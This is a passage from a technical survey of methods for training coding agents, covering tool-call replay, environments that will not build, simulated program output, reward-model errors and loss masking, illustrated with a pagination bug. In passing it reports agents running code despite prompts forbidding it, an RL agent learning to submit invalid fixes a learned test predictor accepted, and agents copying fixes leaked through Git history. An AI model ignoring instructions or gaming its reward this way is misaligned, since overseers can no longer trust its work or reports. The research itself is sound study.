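Singhal and colleagues took their repositories from an NVIDIA pretraining corpus, so NVIDIA's model had probably seen many of the files before, though not arranged as whole repositories. The natural data was probably newer to *daVinci-Dev*'s model, which started from Qwen2.5, an older general-purpose model. *daVinci-Dev* also added pull requests to its rollouts, whereas NVIDIA replaced some of the natural data with trajectories and kept the total number of tokens the same.

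Neither comparison isolates the value of real observations. *daVinci-Dev* states that trajectories from real environments help more than static or simulated ones, but it compares whole training recipes that differ in many other ways. A direct test would keep the actions the same and vary only whether the observations came from a container or a model's predictions.

### Running recorded calls again

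Recording a new rollout requires a model to choose every action, but a tool-call replay reruns the actions from an existing trajectory, so it needs only the repository and its environment. Replay is useful when a log lacks some outputs. It is also necessary after someone edits a trajectory, because changing one step can make later observations wrong.

Lu, Ren and colleagues (*FullStack-Agent*, 2026) used replay for the second purpose. They wanted trajectories of an agent building a website, but the websites they had from GitHub were already finished. One agent read a finished repository and wrote a plausible user request and a development plan. A second agent received the plan, the original repository and an empty template, and rebuilt the website in the template. A program then deleted the steps that depended on the original repository and changed the remaining file paths, so that the trajectory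 looked like work on a single new project.

After these changes, some saved outputs no longer matched the project. The program corrected them as follows:

1. It resets the project to its initial state.
2. It goes through the remaining calls in their original order and reruns each call that changes the project, such as writing a file.
3. When it reaches a call that inspects the project, it runs the call at that point and saves the new output.
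4. It overwrites the old outputs of the inspecting calls with the new ones.

The program must replay the tool calls in their original order because a file can change several times during a trajectory. If it made all the edits first and then ran the calls that inspect files, the agent would appear to read the finished code before writing it.

In the case of the shop's bug, suppose the saved trajectory began with a call that added an import at the top of `shop/views.py`. The import was unnecessary, so someone preparing the training data deleted the call. But the import had moved the rest of the file down by one line, and the saved search result still shows the shifted line numbers.

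| Step | Call | Treatment | Old observation | Observation after replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search("per_page")` | Recompute | `shop/views.py`, line 42, and two lines in `shop/pagination.py` | `shop/views.py`, line 41, and the same two lines |
| 2 | `read("shop/pagination.py")` | Recompute | The original `page_count` | Unchanged |
| 3 | `create` the new test | Rerun | New file saved | Old text kept |
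| 4 | `edit`: the `+ 1` version | Rerun | File saved | Old text kept |
| 5 | `run_tests()` | Recompute | `test_full_pages` fails | Unchanged |
| 6 | `edit`: the correct version | Rerun | File saved | Old text kept |
| 7 | `run_tests()` | Recompute | Both tests pass | Unchanged |
| 8 | `submit()` | Collect the diff | Diff includes the import | Diff without the import |

Deleting the `+ 1` edit at step 4 would cause more trouble. At step 5, `page_count` would still round down, so `test_last_page` would fail and `test_full_pages` would pass. The edit at step 6 would then look for `total // per_page + 1`, which would not be in the file, and the bug would remain. The replay would return correct observations, but the recorded actions would no longer be sensible responses to them.

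Replay also doesn't restore the reasons for an action. In Lu and colleagues' method, the second agent could read the original website's code, and the program later deleted those reads from the history. The code the agent wrote remains, so a student may see details that nothing in the visible history explains. Showing a teacher the finished fix creates the same problem. Lu and colleagues argue that the plan keeps the order of work close to ordinary development. That helps with the sequence of steps, but the source of the details is still hidden.

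Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 2,000 of these trajectories. The websites it built passed 42.3% of front-end tests and 45.4% of back-end tests, up from 37.2% and 38.7% before this training. A model trained on 2,000 trajectories that an agent had produced directly from user requests scored 36.2% and 33.6%. These results support using real repositories, but they aren't evidence for replay itself, because the direct trajectories presumably already had real observations.

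### Checking whether a replay matches the recording

Replaying tool calls can also test an environment. If the calls return the recorded results, the environment is probably close to the original. Shi and colleagues used this test when they rebuilt users' workspaces from logs. Each call gets a rating from 0 to 1, and their replay score is the mean of those ratings.

Calls with low scores show where the rebuilt environment may be wrong. Recovery agents repaired the files or installed software and ran the trajectory again, usually up to three times in all. They had to separate what the user's machine contained at the start from what changed during the session. For example, if the original agent installed a package halfway through, the package must be absent when the replay begins, or an early error about the missing package will not recur.

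Of 143 cases, ten needed hardware or platforms that Shi and colleagues could not provide, and one assessment was incomplete. Of the remaining 132 cases, 119 reached a replay score of at least 0.8. Among cases that had also been scored before the repairs, the mean rose from 0.82 to 0.92. A smaller comparison grouped 29 cases by their score after repairs that only got the environment to start.

| Score after basic repairs | Mean after basic repairs | Mean after full repairs |
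|---|---|---|
| Below 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| 0.70 to 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.92 |
| 0.95 or higher | 0.99 | 0.93 |

The full repairs helped where the first attempt had gone badly but seem to have damaged some environments that already worked. Chance may explain part of this pattern, since cases that score unusually low the first time tend to score higher the next time, and cases that score unusually high tend to score lower. Claude Opus 4.6 also rated the results of its own repairs.

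A high average replay score can hide a serious error. If a trajectory has 40 calls and 39 match perfectly, the score is at least 0.975, even if the one mismatch is a test run that originally failed and now passes. That test run may be the most important observation for training. Comparing the outcome of each test separately is safer. Requiring the report text to match exactly would be too strict, because reports usually include details that can change between runs, such as the running time.

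Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, used a stricter check that covers only files. To find out which step had written each part of an agent's final code change, they reran the file-editing calls on the original files and required the result to match the submitted change exactly. It matched for 96.7% of successful trajectories on SWE-bench Verified, so replaying edits is reliable under good conditions.

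The main study's conditions were favourable, since every trajectory came from the same scaffold, GitHub's Copilot CLI, and ended in success. In 311 of 932 cases on DeepSWE, whose tasks need much larger changes, Goel and colleagues could not trace every block of code to a step. Edits that agents made through shell commands would cause this, because the method reruns only the structured editing calls. A replay can also get an intermediate state wrong and still produce the correct final files, for example if an edit fails but the agent later removed that code.

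### How a replay goes wrong

If a replay leaves out shell commands, a common risk is that it keeps edits the agent undid. Suppose the shop's agent undid the `+ 1` edit with `git checkout shop/pagination.py`, then replaced `total // per_page` with the correct expression. A replay that runs only the editing calls would skip the undo. The second edit would still succeed, because `total // per_page` also occurs in `total // per_page + 1`, and the function would return `(total + per_page - 1) // per_page + 1`. That gives four pages for 11 products and three for 10, so both tests would fail even though every editing call had reported success. Comparing the final files with the submitted diff would reveal the error.

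Inexact text matching can also cause the opposite problem, where an edit that originally worked fails in the replay. The replacement tool that Lu and colleagues used requires the old text to match the file exactly. If the original scaffold ignored differences in spacing, or if the reset file uses tabs where the original had spaces, the tool will find nothing to replace. Their published algorithm overwrites only the outputs of calls that inspect the project, so the trajectory could keep the message "File saved" for an edit that did not happen, followed by a real test report on the unedited code. A replay should stop when a call that originally succeeded now fails.

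Missing environment variables can affect every later observation. Environment variables are settings, such as a database password, that a program reads from the system instead of from its own files. Lu and colleagues required websites to get their database settings this way in some of their tests. Without the variables, the server can't connect to its database, and its tests return connection errors whatever the agent has edited. The agent may also have set a variable itself with `export`. That setting lasts only as long as the shell session, so a replay that opens a new session for each call will lose it.

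Non-deterministic tests can give different results even in a perfect copy of the environment. If a test fails in 10% of runs, the recording and the replay will disagree 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time. When the last test before submission passed in the recording but fails in the replay, the trajectory will show the agent submitting its work right after a failed test. A student model trained on that trajectory could learn to ignore failures. Developers can identify such tests by running them repeatedly, then exclude them or discard the affected trajectories.

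A replay can't detect solutions leaked through version history, because it returns the same leaked text as the original run. A repository's Git data may include commits made after the task's starting commit. If the shop's image still contains the developers' fix, an agent can find it with `git log --all` and copy it. The agent's observations will be real and its tests will pass, but a student trained on the trajectory learns to look up the answer.

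Singhal and colleagues filtered out trajectories with solutions taken from Git history or the internet. In the early snapshot, their filters removed 8,935 trajectories, all but 16 of which were unfinished runs or repetitive loops that ended in failure. Leaks may have been rare in that collection, or the filter for them may have missed some.

It is better to delete later commits, branches and tags from the image before recording. If the developers clean the image only after recording, the command that displayed the fix will return an error in the replay, and the agent will seem to write the correct code with no source for it.

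### Actions that nobody recorded

Even a perfect replay recovers observations only for the recorded actions. It can recover the `test_full_pages` failure after the `+ 1` edit, but not the `NameError` that the `math.ceil` version would have caused.

A replay can, however, return a project to an intermediate state so that someone can try something new from there. Goel and colleagues restored the code as it stood when each agent's own tests first all passed, then ran the benchmark's tests on it. The code already passed the benchmark's tests in 2,948 of 3,031 cases (97.3%). They also removed individual blocks from finished changes and ran the tests again. The researchers could get these results, which were not in the original logs, only because the environments still worked.

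Trying new actions this way goes beyond replay, because a person or a model has to choose them. To reduce covariate shift, these actions should include the mistakes that the student tends to make.

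## Training without running the code

An agent can try unrecorded actions only in a working environment, and many repositories never get one. Two projects from 2026 train repository agents with far fewer containers. One omits program output from most of its training trajectories, and the other uses a language model to predict that output.

### Why many repositories will not run

Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-rebench V2*, extended SWE-rebench's automated method to 20 programming languages. Their agent tried once to set up each of 21,692 repositories and succeeded with about 20%. From 583,809 candidate pull requests, they got 41,349 tasks with at least one FAIL_TO_PASS test. Removing vague issues and unstable tests left 32,079 tasks, whose container images take up about 29 terabytes.

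Some setup failures come from too little effort or skill. The agent picks the wrong language version, misses a system library, or stops when the setup looks complete but isn't. On 103 tasks with known working setups, the best agent succeeded in 27% of single attempts, but when given ten attempts, it succeeded at least once on 63% of the tasks. A stronger model helps too. *RAT* (Huang, Hua and colleagues, 2026) tested several models in the same setup agent and measured the share of a repository's unit tests that passed afterwards. For Python, this was 63.2% with DeepSeek-V3 and 86.8% with GPT-5.2.

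Other failures can't be fixed with more effort. Huang and colleagues list private services, missing passwords, special hardware and old dependencies that nobody can reproduce any more. If the shop's tests had to contact the company's payment service, an outsider couldn't run them, even though `page_count` needs only Python. Size is another obstacle. The setup agent in *Graph-Guided Repository Environment Construction* (2026) failed on 38 of 200 repositories. In 16 of those, it ran out of time or turns, mostly on machine-learning projects and projects with several services.

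A successful build may still be useless for training. *RepoLaunch* (2026) describes a system that built 528 of 693 Python candidates, but only 100 of them became valid tasks. Checks that don't run the code can also be misleading. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) cites a test in which 90% of repositories passed a static check for missing imports, but only 38% passed when the container imported the libraries.

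### SWE-ZERO and SWE-HERO

In *From SWE-ZERO to SWE-HERO*, Ludwig, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) collected about 180,000 Python tasks from existing datasets, but only 13,500 of them had a working container. They used the large set for a first stage of SFT, called SWE-ZERO, and the small set for a second stage, called SWE-HERO. The teacher in both stages was Qwen3-Coder-480B.

In the first stage, the teacher worked in a sandbox that was identical for every task. It could search, read and edit the repository's files, but the sandbox had none of the project's dependencies and the prompt prohibited running Python. For the shop's bug, the teacher would still get real search results and file contents, but to notice the problem with the `+ 1` edit, it would have to read `test_full_pages` and work out that `10 // 5 + 1` is 3.

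The teacher made three to five attempts at each task. It often ignored the prohibition, so a program checked every shell command against a list of permitted ones, which removed 35% of the rollouts. Further filters removed trajectories that changed nothing, reached the step limit, edited files containing the developers' tests, or repeatedly misused the editing tool. Ludwig and colleagues then kept two trajectories for each of 150,000 tasks. These 300,000 trajectories are about 40% shorter than trajectories with code execution.

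None of the filters checks whether the fix works. The teacher solves 59.4% of SWE-bench Verified when it can't run code, so a large share of the 300,000 fixes are probably wrong.

In the second stage, the teacher made one attempt per task in the real containers. This produced 13,200 trajectories, which Ludwig and colleagues also kept whether or not the fix passed its tests. The table shows results for the 32-billion-parameter student, which started from Qwen2.5-Coder.

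| Training | Code runs during the test | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Multilingual |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | No | 57.5% | no result |
| Second stage only | Yes | 55.7% | 30.8% |
| Both stages | No | 57.7% | 42.2% |
| Both stages | Yes | 62.2% | 44.1% |

The second stage added 4.7 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 5.9 and 6.3 points for the 7B and 14B students. When the fully trained 32B student couldn't run code (third row), it did no better than the student with only the first stage of training. The executed trajectories therefore seem to have taught it to use test results, while its ability to find and fix bugs by reading code stayed about the same.

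The first stage made an even larger difference, especially in other programming languages, where it raised the score from 30.8% to 44.1% although all the training tasks were in Python. But the student trained in both stages had about 24 times as many trajectories as the one trained only in the second, so the comparison can't show whether the same number of executed trajectories would have done as well or better. Ludwig and colleagues cite a model of the same size, OpenSWE-32B, that reached 62.4% with 45,000 executable environments. Leaving out execution is a useful way to reach a similar score with fewer resources, but this doesn't show that an agent has to learn to read code before it learns to run it.

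More trajectories helped, with diminishing returns. In a separate test, the 14B student trained on the first stage alone scored 42.1% with 4,000 pull requests and 49.1% with 150,000, a gain of about 1.3 points per doubling. The tasks come from roughly 3,500 repositories, about as many as SWE-rebench's executable tasks cover. The experiment therefore gives better evidence about the value of adding many more tasks per repository than about the value of using repositories that nobody can build.

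### How much an agent loses when it can't run code

Ludwig and colleagues also applied the same restriction to three existing open models, whose scores on SWE-bench Verified fell by 10 to 14 points. MiniMax-M2.5, for example, solved 80.2% of the tasks when it could execute code and 69.5% when it could not.

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, found a much smaller loss. They tested Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2 on 200 SWE-bench tasks. Without execution, the two agents solved 1.25 percentage points fewer on average, a difference that was not statistically significant. The prompt told the agents not to run tests, but Claude Code sometimes did anyway. When the researchers blocked the commands, it solved 63 of 100 tasks, compared with 67 when it could run anything.

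The models and scaffolds differ between the two studies, and the agents in the second one could still use a basic Python interpreter. The samples are also small, and only one of six comparisons was precise enough to rule out a difference of 5 points. Still, Lin and colleagues offer a plausible reason why execution may add little. In 81% to 100% of the commercial agents' failures, the fix had passed the tests the agent chose to run. An agent that ran only `test_last_page` after the `+ 1` edit would get a real result and still submit the wrong fix.

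### SWE-World's two predictors

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) keeps the full loop, including test runs, but replaces the container with models. The agent still searches, reads and edits real files in a sandbox, because these operations take few resources and an invented file could mislead it badly. One model predicts the output when the agent runs a program, and a second predicts the result of the scoring tests when the agent submits its work.

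| | Output predictor | Test predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Issue, with a short analysis of the bug | The same |
| Reference solution | The developers' fix | The same |
| Agent's work | Changes so far | Final changes |
| Code to run | The command and the code it executes | The test command and the test code |
| Scoring tests | Not included | FAIL_TO_PASS and PASS_TO_PASS |
| Prediction | Printed text, error messages and exit code | Test report, then a reward of 0 or 1 |

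Both predictors receive the reference solution, which the agent never gets. Suppose the shop's agent runs the tests after its `+ 1` edit. The output predictor receives the edited line, the correct line and the test code, and has to work out that 10 products now give 3 pages. Comparing the two lines makes the mistake easier to spot.

This design works only for bugs that someone has already fixed. A predictor given the existing fix may also wrongly reject a valid fix that looks different, or write an error message that hints at the solution. Sun and colleagues don't measure either effect.

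The predictors' training data came from running agents in real containers and recording the results. Failed rollouts were as useful as successful ones, since the aim was to learn what the container returns. The runs produced about 26,000 examples for the output predictor and 21,000 for the test predictor, with the test examples split equally between passes and failures. Another model received each real result and wrote reasoning that could have led to it, as if it didn't know the answer. A judge model removed reasoning that gave the result away. The predictors, based on Qwen2.5 models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, could then learn to reason before answering.

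### Predicted output during a task

To test the output predictor, Sun and colleagues had the same agent, MiniMax-M2.1, work on SWE-bench Verified with program output from different sources. They graded all final fixes with real tests.

| Source of program output | Resolve rate |
|---|---|
| Real container | 68.4% |
| Trained predictor, 72B | 60.2% |
| GLM-4.7, prompted but not trained for this | 59.4% |
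| MiniMax-M2.1, prompted but not trained for this | 56.2% |
| Trained predictor, 32B | 55.2% |

Even the best predictor lowered the agent's score by 8.2 points, although the predictor had the developers' fix for every task. It was only slightly better than GLM-4.7, which had no special training.

The experiment did not test the agent with no program output. The nearest comparison is the newer MiniMax-M2.5, which lost 10.7 points when Ludwig and colleagues prevented it from executing code. The versions and scaffolds differ, but this rough comparison suggests that predicted output may help little more than no output. Bad predictions may even be worse than none, since the agent lost 13.2 points with the smaller predictor. Without test results, an agent has to check its work by reading the code, whereas a false "passed" gives it a reason to stop checking.

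Some prediction errors matter more than others. If a predicted error message has the wrong line number, the agent can find the right one in the file. If the predictor wrongly predicts that `test_full_pages` passes after the `+ 1` edit, the agent will probably submit the bug. If it predicts a failure after the correct edit, the agent may undo a working fix.

### Predicted output in training data

Training on the same kind of feedback did no visible harm. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned one 32B student model on 5,700 trajectories from real containers and another on 5,700 from SWE-World, then tested both with real execution.

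| Training trajectories | Number | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Real containers | 5,700 | 51.4% |
| SWE-World | 5,700 | 52.2% |
| Both | 9,300 | 53.8% |

The simulated trajectories came from the smaller predictor, the one that had cost the agent 13.2 points during a task.

One likely reason is that SFT trained the student only on the agent's reasoning and actions, not on the predicted output. The agent's actions also fit the output it received, even when that output was false. If the predictor wrongly reported a failure, the agent looked for its cause, which is sensible behavior for the student to learn. In a faulty tool-call replay, by contrast, the observations can be real while the recorded actions no longer respond to them. For SFT, a sensible response to an observation may matter more than whether the observation is true, though nobody has tested this separately.

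This experiment is the most direct evidence so far against *daVinci-Dev*'s claim that real trajectories help more than simulated ones. But it is only one comparison, and the difference of 0.8 points is four tasks out of 500, which is closer to a tie than a win for simulation. The two sets may also have covered different tasks. Sun and colleagues state that only the source of feedback differed, but according to their training details, the simulated rollouts also drew on 16,600 newly collected tasks, chosen without requiring a container. More varied tasks could have made up for worse feedback.

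The simulation's predictors learned from tens of thousands of real container outputs, and every search result and file in the trajectories was real. So the experiment shows only that some training trajectories don't need real program output, not that developers could do without real execution altogether.

### Errors in the reward

Wrong labels seem to do fairly little harm in SFT. Sun and colleagues kept only the trajectories that the test predictor accepted, and on benchmark tasks about 22% of the fixes it accepted were wrong. SWE-HERO didn't filter for success. In both cases the student still improved a great deal, presumably because a trajectory with a wrong fix can contain good searches and sensible edits.

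In RL the label is the reward, and training looks for whatever increases it. The 72B test predictor agreed with the real tests on 77.0% of trajectories, and the 32B version used for RL on 75.4%. From the published figures for the smaller one, it accepts about 77% of correct fixes and 27% of wrong ones. If `s` and `f` are these two shares, the average reward is

```
E[predicted reward] = f + (s − f) · P(fix is correct)
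                    ≈ 0.27 + 0.50 · P(fix is correct)
```

If the errors were random, RL would still push the agent towards correct fixes, with a signal about half as strong as with perfect tests. But `f` is an average over the wrong fixes that agents submitted. The predictor will accept some kinds of wrong fix more often than others, so an agent can raise its reward by submitting more of those, without solving more tasks.

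With a weaker version of the predictor, which predicted the verdict without reasoning first, the agent learned to submit quick, invalid fixes that the predictor accepted. Its trajectories became drastically shorter about 20 steps into RL. In a separate comparison on 4,000 training examples, reasoning raised the test predictor's accuracy from 57.8% to 71.2%. Adding reasoning to the output predictor made little difference, raising the agent's resolve rate only from 55.2% to 56.0%.

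With the reasoning version, training stayed stable and the 32B agent improved from 52.0% to 55.0% on the real tests. Sun and colleagues did not run the same RL in real containers, so we don't know how much more the agent would have improved with rewards from real test runs.

They also used the test predictor to choose the best of eight attempts at each task, which raised the score to 68.2%. By their description, the predictor had access to the developers' fix and the scoring tests for each benchmark task, so someone with an unsolved bug could not get this improvement.

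A model that is good at choosing among attempts also isn't necessarily safe to use as a reward. In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained reward models that read a trajectory and estimate, from 0 to 1, whether it solved the task. Two early versions were almost equally good at picking the best attempt, with gains of 4.7 and 4.5 points. In RL, one led to steady improvement and the other to collapse. Picking the best attempt requires only that a correct one gets the top score, while RL uses the scores of all attempts. The version that failed gave many wrong fixes high scores and many correct ones low scores.

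Shum and colleagues then compared rewards for a 30B agent whose rollouts still ran in real containers. The agent reached 51.8% on SWE-bench Verified with real tests as the only reward, and 54.8% with both the tests and a good reward model. With the good reward model alone, it improved faster at first but had a weaker final result. With a poorly calibrated reward model, whose scores didn't match the actual chance of success, it solved only 21.0% of SWE-bench Multilingual, compared with 33.3% when it trained with tests alone. It therefore makes sense for a developer with only a few working containers to save them for RL and use the tasks without containers for SFT.

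## Choosing which parts of a trajectory to train on

The student model in *SWE-World* learned from partly false program output without visible harm, probably because it was trained to predict only the agent's own text. Loss masking makes this possible by leaving chosen tokens in the model's context without training the model to predict them.

### How loss masking works

Loss masking adds a factor `m_t` to the usual next-token loss:

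```
L(θ) = − Σ_t m_t · log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t-1}) / Σ_t m_t
```

The factor is 1 for tokens the model should learn to predict and 0 for the rest. A value between 0 and 1 gives a token less weight. The table applies the most common mask to an excerpt from the shop example, in which the agent runs the tests after its `+ 1` edit and then corrects the line. The probabilities are invented, and most real tokens are shorter than those shown.

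| Token | Source | `m_t` | Probability | −log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `run_tests` | Agent | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| `()` | Agent | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `test_full_pages` | Environment | 0 | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| `failed:` | Environment | 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| `expected` | Environment | 0 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `2,` | Environment | 0 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| `got` | Environment | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| `3` | Environment | 0 | 0.70 | 0.36 |
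| `edit` | Agent | 1 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| `(total + per_page - 1)` | Agent | 1 | 0.20 | 1.61 |

With this mask, the loss is the average over the four agent tokens, about 0.49. Without it, the test report's tokens would account for 60% of the total loss, so much of the training would go into predicting test reports.

The masked report still affects what the model learns. When the model predicts the corrected expression, its context includes the report that the code returned 3 pages instead of the expected 2, so training strengthens the link between that report and the correction. Deleting the report would teach the model to change the line for no visible reason.

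### Observations

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training models after pretraining, says that masking tool results in SFT is non-negotiable, because a model trained to predict them learns to invent results instead of calling the tool. The scaffold normally limits this risk by stopping the model at the end of a tool call and inserting the real output, but a model that keeps writing past that point could still make up a test report.

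The argument for predicting observations is that it requires understanding what an action does. If a model can predict that `test_full_pages` will get 3 pages after the `+ 1` edit, it has the information it needs to avoid that edit.

#### Code World Model and daVinci-Dev

Meta built its 32-billion-parameter Code World Model around this idea. *CWM* (2025) describes two kinds of mid-training data that include observations. The first is execution traces, which show the values of a program's variables after each line. For `page_count(11, 5)`, a trace would list `total` as 11 and `per_page` as 5, then the return value 2. The second is 3 million trajectories of agents fixing bugs in containers. The model learned to predict both the agent's turns and the environment's, but Meta masked a random half of the observations because the observations were too similar to each other.

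Meta tested the data on smaller models with 8 billion parameters, adding one source at a time. The table shows how well the models predicted the output of short Python functions on a test called CruxEval, and how many SWE-bench Verified tasks they solved after SFT.

| Mid-training data | CruxEval output | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| None of the three sources | 45.4% | 14.6% |
| Pull requests | 44.6% | 18.6% |
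| Pull requests and execution traces | 73.9% | 18.4% |
| Pull requests, traces and agent trajectories | 74.5% | 22.1% |

Execution traces made the models much better at predicting what code does, but no better at fixing bugs. Agent trajectories added 3.7 points, but they contain actions as well as observations, and Meta didn't test them with the observations masked. The experiment therefore supports training on trajectories, but provides little evidence about whether to predict the observations in them. The trace result is slightly discouraging for predicting observations, since it shows that a model can learn to predict execution without becoming a better agent, at least before RL.

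*daVinci-Dev* leaves the same question open. According to its appendix, it used no loss mask in mid-training, and it does not compare this with a masked version.

#### NVIDIA's comparison

Singhal and colleagues compared the two options by mid-training the same 30-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens, once with tool responses in the loss and once without. Both versions then went through identical SFT. The version trained to predict tool responses solved 27.5% of SWE-bench Verified, and the other solved 37.8%. With three attempts per task, the figures were 41.6% and 53.0%.

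Each result comes from one run, but the gap is far larger than the one or two points Singhal and colleagues attribute to noise. It is also surprisingly large given that trajectories make up only about a tenth of their mixture. They don't report a score without mid-training under the same SFT recipe, so it is unclear whether predicting observations hurt the model or only cancelled the benefit of the trajectories. The recipe was also an early one, and both scores are well below the 63.5% the model later reached, so better SFT might have narrowed the gap.

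Their explanation is that tool responses are often long and noisy, and that predicting them may use capacity the model needs for learning actions. The shop example shows why some observations are poor targets. When the agent first opens `shop/pagination.py`, nothing in its context determines the file's contents, so the model can only guess or memorise. Once it has read the code and the tests, it can work out the test result. *Antares* (2026), a study of agents that locate security flaws, also argues against predicting terminal output, because it is highly specific to each repository. Its training instead encourages the model to represent observations with similar functions in similar ways.

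Singhal and colleagues do train on some program output. Their mixture includes build and system logs, which the model learns to predict, apart from items such as timestamps and hashes.

#### Results after reinforcement learning

The order of training may matter too. *Don't Mask the Environment* (Zhang, Makhija and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 50,000 terminal trajectories, in which observations made up about 45% of the tokens. Some models learned to predict only the actions, while others learned to predict both actions and observations, with equal weight per token. All then went through the same RL, with no observation loss. The table shows results on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and on a separate set of code-editing tasks.

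| Test | 4B, actions only | 4B, both | 8B, actions only | 8B, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench after SFT, one attempt | 4.5% | 4.4% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| Terminal-Bench after RL, one attempt | 5.6% | 7.2% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Terminal-Bench after RL, solved at least once in 16 attempts | 18.0% | 19.1% | 23.6% | 27.0% |
| Code editing after RL, one attempt | 9.7% | 13.9% | 12.7% | 14.2% |

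Training models to predict observations as well as actions brought no clear benefit after SFT but several after RL. Zhang and colleagues found that training on actions alone made a model worse at predicting terminal output than it had been before SFT. The models trained on both kept a wider range of plausible commands during RL, which helps when an agent gets many attempts. The evidence is still thin because the difference between 23.6% and 27.0% is three tasks out of 89, and the reported error margins cover repeated attempts but not repeated training runs.

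*ECHO* (Shrivastava, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2026) adds a loss for predicting observations to RL. Its RL method compares 16 rollouts of the same task, so the model can't learn from the rewards if all 16 fail. Often fewer than 15% of the 8B model's rollouts succeeded. The observation loss lets the model learn from failed rollouts too. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, with five attempts at each of 89 tasks, adding this loss raised the 8B model's score from 2.7% to 5.2% (12 to 23 successes) and a 14B model's from 5.2% to 10.8% (23 to 48 successes).

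The gain nearly disappeared for an 8B model that had already gone through SFT on about 15,000 expert trajectories, which improved only from 7.6% to 7.9%. Zhang and colleagues' own 8B model, after action-only SFT, scored 9.6% with the method and 12.3% with ordinary RL. Observation prediction may therefore help mainly models with little earlier training as agents.

The weight of the observation loss also matters. Shrivastava and colleagues found that values from 0.01 to 0.05 worked. At 0.1, performance stalled or fell, and at 0.2 the agent could collapse into rollouts whose output was easy to predict but useless. They also excluded the scaffold's standard format warnings, which the model memorised within about 60 training steps.

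#### Why the results differ

One possible explanation is that Singhal and colleagues measured their models too early, since the benefit that Zhang and colleagues found appeared only after RL. But the NVIDIA model also did worse with three attempts, so it showed no sign of the trade between reliability and variety that the 8B model made. Its deficit relative to the masked version was 27%, which is a lot for RL to make up, while the 8B model's deficit after SFT was 14%.

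The weight and content of the observations seem more promising explanations. Singhal and colleagues gave full weight to long file dumps and logs from more than ten scaffolds. Meta masked half of its observations, and Shrivastava and colleagues gave a small weight to output from the agent's own commands. A useful experiment would repeat the NVIDIA comparison with a lower weight on observations, or with only those the model could infer from its context, and test the models again after RL.

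### Failed tool calls

Even a successful trajectory usually contains some calls that failed, for example because the agent misspelled a file name. *SWE-Mirror* (2025) distinguishes three ways to handle them. Developers can train on the failed call like any other, remove the whole turn, or keep the turn in the context but mask the call from the loss.

Zhan, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *KAT-Coder Technical Report*, chose masking for a coding model from the Chinese company Kuaishou. They had collected trajectories from commercial products such as Claude Code, where agents use dozens of tools and often call them incorrectly. Their method finds failed calls in the execution logs and excludes them from the loss. The error message and the agent's correction stay in the trajectory, so the model learns to write the correction but not the mistake. They don't report how the model performs without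 this step.

*SWE-Lego* (2026) reports a gain of more than 2 points from a similar method. The method searches the terminal output for error messages and masks the agent's turn that caused each one, unless the error occurred while the agent was reproducing a bug or running tests. The shop example shows why this exception matters.

| Agent's call | Result | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| `edit` with old text that isn't in the file | "Text not found" | Mask |
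| The same `edit` with the right text | "File saved" | Train |
| The `+ 1` edit | "File saved" | Train, although the edit is wrong |
| `run_tests()` | `test_full_pages` fails | Train |

The last call did what it should and was one of the most useful actions in the trajectory, but a simple search for the word "fails" would have masked it. The third row shows a limit of the method. The `+ 1` edit was a valid tool call, so the student learns to write it, even though a later test shows it was wrong. Masking it would require someone to judge the agent's reasoning as well as its tool use.

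Masking is also limited in that it stops training from making mistakes more likely but doesn't teach the model to avoid them. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) nevertheless reports that masking errors consistently improved 4B and 8B models that analyse satellite images, which suggests the benefit isn't limited to coding.

Removing the whole turn has a bigger drawback. The student will make mistakes of its own, and if every failed call has been removed from the training data, it has no examples of what to do next. *FC-SWE* (2026) provides only indirect evidence of this, since it studied whole failed attempts in RL rather than single tool calls in SFT. It trained an agent that gets a second attempt after a failure. Normally the second attempt included the failed fix, the test feedback and the earlier history. When it included only the original issue during training, the agent's success on first attempts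 fell slightly, from 41.7% to 40.4%, but the share of initially failed tasks it solved on the second attempt fell from 19.0% to 12.6%.

Meta was stricter when selecting trajectories for SFT. It chose ones from earlier RL runs that passed all hidden tests, and its criteria included having no tool errors. *CWM* states that this reduced habits that RL had failed to remove, such as making faulty edits. But the model had already seen failures in mid-training and would encounter its own mistakes again in the final RL stage. A developer who stops after SFT has more reason to keep examples of recovering from mistakes.

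### The student's own turns

In some trajectories, the student starts and a teacher takes over partway through. Lauffer and colleagues trained only on the teacher's turns in these trajectories and kept the student's turns as context. They also tested training on the student's turns as well.

| Student | Benchmark | Before this training | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | SWE-bench Verified | 31.2% | 40.0% | 31.8% |
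| 7B | SWE-bench Lite | 13.3% | 17% | 17% |

For the 32B model, training on the student's turns removed almost all of the gain. The resulting model's failures also resembled those of the original student. GPT-5 attributed 47% of its failed submissions to not following instructions, compared with 41% for the original student and 24% for the masked version.

One reason may be that the success label is misleading for the student's part of a mixed trajectory. For example, a success filter would keep the yamllint run, and without a mask the student would train on its own 29 turns of unproductive reading as if they had led to the fix.

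This doesn't explain why masking made no difference at 7B. The two experiments used different benchmarks and different teachers, and the 7B student's teacher was an open 32B model that was itself prone to loops. The smaller gap between student and teacher might make the student's turns less harmful. Training on trajectories written entirely by the student also had little effect at 7B but caused a severe drop at 32B. Masking is the safer choice, since it helped one model a great deal and did no harm to the other.

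### Whole trajectories

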